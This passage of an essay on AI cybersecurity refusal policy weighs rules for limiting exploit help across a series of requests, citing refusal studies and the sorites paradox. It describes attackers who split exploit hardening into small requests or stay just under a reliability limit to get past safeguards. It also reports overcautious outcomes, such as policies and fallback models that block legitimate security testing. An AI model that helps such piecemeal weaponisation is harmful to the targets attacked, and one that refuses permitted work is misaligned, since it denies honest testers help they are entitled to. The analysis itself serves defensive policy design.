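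None of this stops an approved user from misusing her own account. Verification establishes fairly well who is doing the work, but Anthropic mostly relies on the organisation's word that it gets permission before each test. The dental chain's tester could finish her contract and use the same exploit on a rival chain that never agreed to a test, and her requests to the model might not change. But she would be taking a bigger risk than an anonymous attacker, because the developer would have her employer's name and probably a record of the conversation.

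## How could a rule cover the whole sequence?

Verified access helps a developer decide who may do exploit work, but the developer must still decide how far everyone else may take a demonstration. A rule setting that limit can depend on the change a user requests, the resulting program, certain features of an attack, or the user's authority and purpose.

### Four kinds of rule

Suppose someone who has written the calculator note asks a chat model for three small changes in turn: making it work more often, making it harder to detect, and packaging it for delivery.

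Under a *change rule*, the AI refuses a request only if the change itself would add a lot of danger. Under a *result rule*, it refuses if the whole program would pass a set limit after the change, so this rule is a kind of cumulative line. Under a *feature rule*, it refuses requests for evasion or delivery features, whatever came before. Under a *user rule*, its answer depends on who is asking, why, and with whose permission.

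| Rule | Work more often | Harder to detect | Package for delivery | What the developer must see | Honest user it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Allows | Allows | Allows | The latest request | A tester who describes her whole job in one message |
| Result | Allows up to the limit | Allows up to the limit | Allows up to the limit | The whole program and how well it would work | A software company that needs a dependable exploit to check its repair |
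| Feature | Allows without limit | Refuses | Refuses | Signs of evasion or delivery in the request or answer | A team hired to test a company's alarms |
| User | Allows for approved testers | Allows for approved testers | Allows for approved testers | Identity, purpose and the owner's permission | A skilled researcher without credentials |

The change rule can let through any number of small additions, as in the example with invented hazard scores. It also penalises candour, because a tester who explains everything at the start gets a refusal they could have avoided by asking in pieces.

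A result rule fixes this but requires much more of the monitor. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* argues that when a request doesn't state a harmful purpose, answering safely requires working out the request's consequences. In its tests of nine AI agents on about 2,200 such requests, safety varied widely.

A feature rule is easier to apply, but it lets a user make an exploit as reliable as she likes. A developer could combine the two rules by refusing all requests to add evasion or delivery and using a result rule for reliability. This is probably the most workable option for unverified users, because it limits the hardest judgement to one property of the code.

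A user rule depends on facts that a model usually can't check. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, accept this and propose that an agent inspect its target, then decide based on both what it finds and the user's stated intent. They found that models relied heavily on the target's web address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task on dummy servers that carried the addresses of real sites, but refused none when the researchers had built vulnerable pages into real sites. Across eight models, agents checked the target and then refused, as the researchers wanted, in only 18 of 800 attempts on the realistic sites.

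The same researchers propose that agents always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always allow practice targets, and judge the rest by context. Under that scheme, an agent might refuse to test the dental surgeries even if the surgeries had hired the tester. Inspecting the target also can't help when a chat model writes an exploit for later use, because the model has no target to inspect.

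### A framework based on content

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, set out a more detailed way to judge requests. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company. Their framework rates a request on five dimensions, assuming that the model fully complies:

| Dimension | What the rater estimates | Scale |
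|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of the work of an attack the model would do | None, minimal, meaningful, or full |
| Offensive Risk | How much harm the attack could cause, considering its scale, reversibility and chance of detection | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | How much expertise the answer would show | Layperson to expert with over ten years' experience |
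| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users make such a request | Extremely rare to extremely common |

The raters ignore what the user says about her purpose. To support this, Linder and colleagues compare two requests to collect likely passwords from a company's cloud storage and delete the logs. Three leading models refused the version with an openly malicious introduction but complied with the version without it, so an attacker only had to leave out the introduction. The experts rated the actions as a meaningful contribution to an attack, with moderate risk, low to moderate complexity, limited defensive benefit and few legitimate uses.

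This argument gives developers good reason not to trust a harmless explanation, but less reason to ignore a harmful one. A user who says she wants to rob the surgeries has given useful evidence, even if most thieves wouldn't say so. A developer can count stated malice against a request and still give no credit for a harmless explanation.

Linder and colleagues also object to banning broad topics, because such bans block valuable defensive work and apply equally to requests with very different risks. They compare two requests to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a type of network equipment. Standard catalogues of attack methods put both in the same category. Under the framework, the Windows request has low risk and is quite common among honest users, while the other has medium risk, requires expert knowledge and is quite uncommon.

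One set of worked examples is similar to gradual hardening. If a user asks the model to scan a private program for common flaws, the model's contribution to an attack is minimal. It becomes meaningful if she also asks for exploits for any flaws found, and full or nearly full if she then asks the model to find targets and run the exploits against them.

Developers need a policy to turn the ratings into decisions about which requests to allow. Linder and colleagues offer three sample policies without recommending any. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and they admit that it would block much legitimate work. For example, it would block a request to review and strengthen a company's internet address settings, because they rate the request's defensive benefit as significant but its risk as medium.

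Sample policies from Linder and colleagues suggest how a rule might treat the request for reliability. Suppose experts rate it as a meaningful contribution with medium risk, practitioner-level complexity, moderate defensive benefit and quite uncommon legitimate use. Only the most permissive of the three policies allows that combination. If the experts instead call the benefit significant and the use quite common, the middle policy allows the request too. So the answer can depend on an estimate of how common legitimate use is, which Linder and colleagues call highly subjective.

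### From one request to a series

The framework scores single requests. Linder and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient", citing the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which divided its work into separate tasks. They leave scoring a series of requests to future work.

Part of the extension would be simple, because the rater would need to see more of the record but the framework wouldn't need a new dimension. Suppose a weaponized exploit takes ten days of expert work, the demonstration accounts for four of them, and five further answers each save the user one day. Each answer supplies a tenth of the work, which seems minimal when rated alone, but after the fifth only one day's work is left. The framework already defines contribution partly by the work that remains, so a rater who could see the whole program might well rate the last request's contribution as nearly full.

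Other parts would be harder. The ratings are categories, so two "minimal" contributions can't be added together, and someone would have to rate the combined result afresh. Frequency would have to refer to whole projects, since a common request can be unusual after the nine before it. Developers would also need software to do the rating. So far experts have done it by hand, and they sometimes disagreed, for instance about whether a task required one to three years of experience or more than three. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the framework, describes only three levels for each dimension, which might reduce such disagreements but would also make gradual changes harder to see.

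Irregular's earlier and broader guidance, *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), does consider a user's past requests. It recommends looking at how long someone has used the service, how they have used it, and how their requests have progressed. For example, a new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques might deserve more concern than someone with a long record of defensive research. The guidance also suggests treating a newly published flaw more cautiously than an old one that most people have repaired.

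The guidance lists five responses: allow, allow and monitor, allow after verification, refuse and monitor, and refuse. A developer can also grant provisional access and have people review the user's behaviour. Irregular strongly suggests requiring verification for dual-use work above a certain level of complexity, because basic knowledge is easy to find elsewhere and most experts work for organisations that can prove who they are.

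Complexity is a poor warning sign for reliability work, though, because much of that work is tedious rather than difficult. The guidance calls for developers to consider the history, and the later framework provides a careful way to rate content, but neither includes a method for scoring a progression of requests.

### The problem of the heap

A result rule needs a limit, and there is no obvious place to set one for reliability. This is a version of the sorites paradox. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that a million grains don't make a heap either.

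According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a series of cases that differ only slightly from one to the next, with the word clearly true of the first case and false of the last. Reliability provides one. Take a flaw that anyone on the internet can reach, so that an attacker lacks little besides dependable code. Let *D*(*n*) mean that an exploit which works *n* times in 100 is still only a demonstration. Then:

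*D*(33) is true.

For every *n*, if *D*(*n*) is true, so is *D*(*n* + 1).

Therefore *D*(100) is true.

The conclusion is wrong for this flaw, but nobody can name the percentage at which the second premise fails. Some philosophers think a sharp boundary exists but we can't know where it is, and others think no fact settles the borderline cases. Neither view gives a developer a percentage to use. A boundary is easier to identify for evasion and delivery, because a single addition, such as the ability to spread without human help, can make an obvious difference.

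The paradox also has a "forced march" version, in which a speaker judges the series one step at a time and each verdict seems to commit her to the next. A chat model might be similarly bound if it treats its last answer as a precedent. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving eight models 50 ambiguous security requests, with and without a fabricated history. The models complied with 75.3 percent of the requests when there was no history, 81.0 percent when the history showed them accepting the same request, and 57.8 percent when it showed them refusing it. The increase after an acceptance was small and varied across repeated tests, so precedent seems to push models towards refusal more than towards compliance.

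In another test, the conversation went through an explanation, a discussion of feasibility and a limited demonstration before the user asked for another version. Compliance fell from 74.2 to 57.2 percent, or to 60.3 percent if the user also said that the previous version had failed. This is the closest published test to a request for reliability, and its result is more encouraging than those of older studies, in which splitting a task made models comply more. But the original request stayed in the conversation, so the models didn't have to infer the goal from the steps. Their added caution also wasn't very selective, as they fully answered 180 of 200 benign requests instead of 199.

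### A limit that is partly arbitrary

A developer can set a limit without solving the paradox, as courts do. *Holmes, Oliver Wendell, Jr. (1841–1935)*, a profile of the US Supreme Court justice, describes his view that two very different cases suggest a clear distinction, which becomes harder to trace as new cases fall between them. In his view, judges eventually draw an arbitrary line for policy reasons.

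Suppose the developer allows exploits that work up to half the time. A limit of 49 or 51 percent would do as well, but the developer can have good reasons for setting it near half. The dental software company needed about ten failed attempts in a row to check its repair with the original note. It needs six with an exploit that works half the time, and two with one that works nine times in ten. The limit therefore means the company must run a few extra attempts on its own test machine.

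An attacker who learns the limit on reliability can stop just short of it. One attempt at each of the four hundred surgeries would then break into about 200 of them. If failed attempts did no damage and were independent of each other, five attempts at each would break into about 388, or about 347 with the original note, which works one time in three. So a limit on reliability does little against someone who can keep trying unnoticed. It works much better if the attacker also can't evade detection, because repeated failures then crash programs and set off alarms.

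A developer should assume that every attacker will get code just below the limit, and ask whether it would be willing to give that code to all of them. The limit is too high if an attacker could finish the exploit from there in an hour, or with one question to a weaker model. Keeping the limit secret wouldn't help for long, because a user can find it by asking for improvements until the model refuses. Secrecy would also make it harder for honest testers to plan their work.

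Courts can judge an arrangement by what it does, even when people have structured it to stay within the law. In 1930 the Supreme Court ruled on an oil company that sold gasoline in Mississippi with documents describing the sales as shipments to Louisiana. The company argued that Mississippi couldn't tax interstate trade. The Court upheld the tax because the buyers had received the gasoline in Mississippi, although Justice Holmes admitted in the opinion that the case was close. A developer could likewise judge a series of requests by what it produces, however the user has divided it. But a monitor has only a transcript and perhaps a few seconds, whereas the Court knew who the parties were and had months to consider the evidence.

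### After a late crossing

A monitor may not detect that a user has gone beyond what the rule allows until several answers later. The developer can stop the next answer but can't take back the earlier ones, and the user may already have saved the code.

*Refusal* is the simplest response. In the ten-day example, refusing at the start would deny the attacker six days of help, while refusing after the fifth answer would deny only one. A refusal may also make the model more careful for the rest of the conversation, as the drop in compliance after a fabricated refusal suggests, but the user can avoid that effect by opening a new conversation. The developer can also offer what Yang and colleagues call bounded assistance, which is useful help without the operational part. For the booking program, the model could decline to improve the exploit and help repair the flaw.

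A developer who wants to avoid cutting users off can have a weaker model take over. This makes sense when the remaining work is beyond that model, but late in a sequence the difficult part may already be finished, and the weaker model receives a conversation that contains nearly complete code. If the weaker model has strong safeguards, the user may get no help. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes trials on a biology task in which Claude Opus 4.8 took over every request and then refused as well. It also found that Claude Opus 5 mentioned Anthropic's verification programme when refusing requests on security topics, so an honest tester at least learns where to apply. Safety interventions caused 1.3 percent of trials to fail, excluding trials in which a restriction in the test environment prevented the agent from finishing.

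Human review is slower, but a reviewer can read the whole conversation and ask the customer for evidence of permission. The main reason to use it is to avoid punishing the wrong person. It can't do much about code already delivered, and a user who notices the delay can take the last version elsewhere.

*Account action*, such as suspension, stops the user from getting more help through that account. It harms a professional tester far more than someone who can easily open another account. Because of false alarms, a human should normally review the case first, unless the user has shown a clear intention to attack someone.

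None of these responses makes the existing exploit less useful. But the conversation may identify the vulnerability the exploit depends on, and the developer could warn the software's maker so that a fix reaches the surgeries before the attacker does. This would work when the maker can fix the flaw quickly and customers will install the fix quickly. It can also cause problems for honest researchers, who may have promised a client confidentiality or arranged their own date for reporting the flaw. The developer should therefore contact the user first unless an attack seems close.
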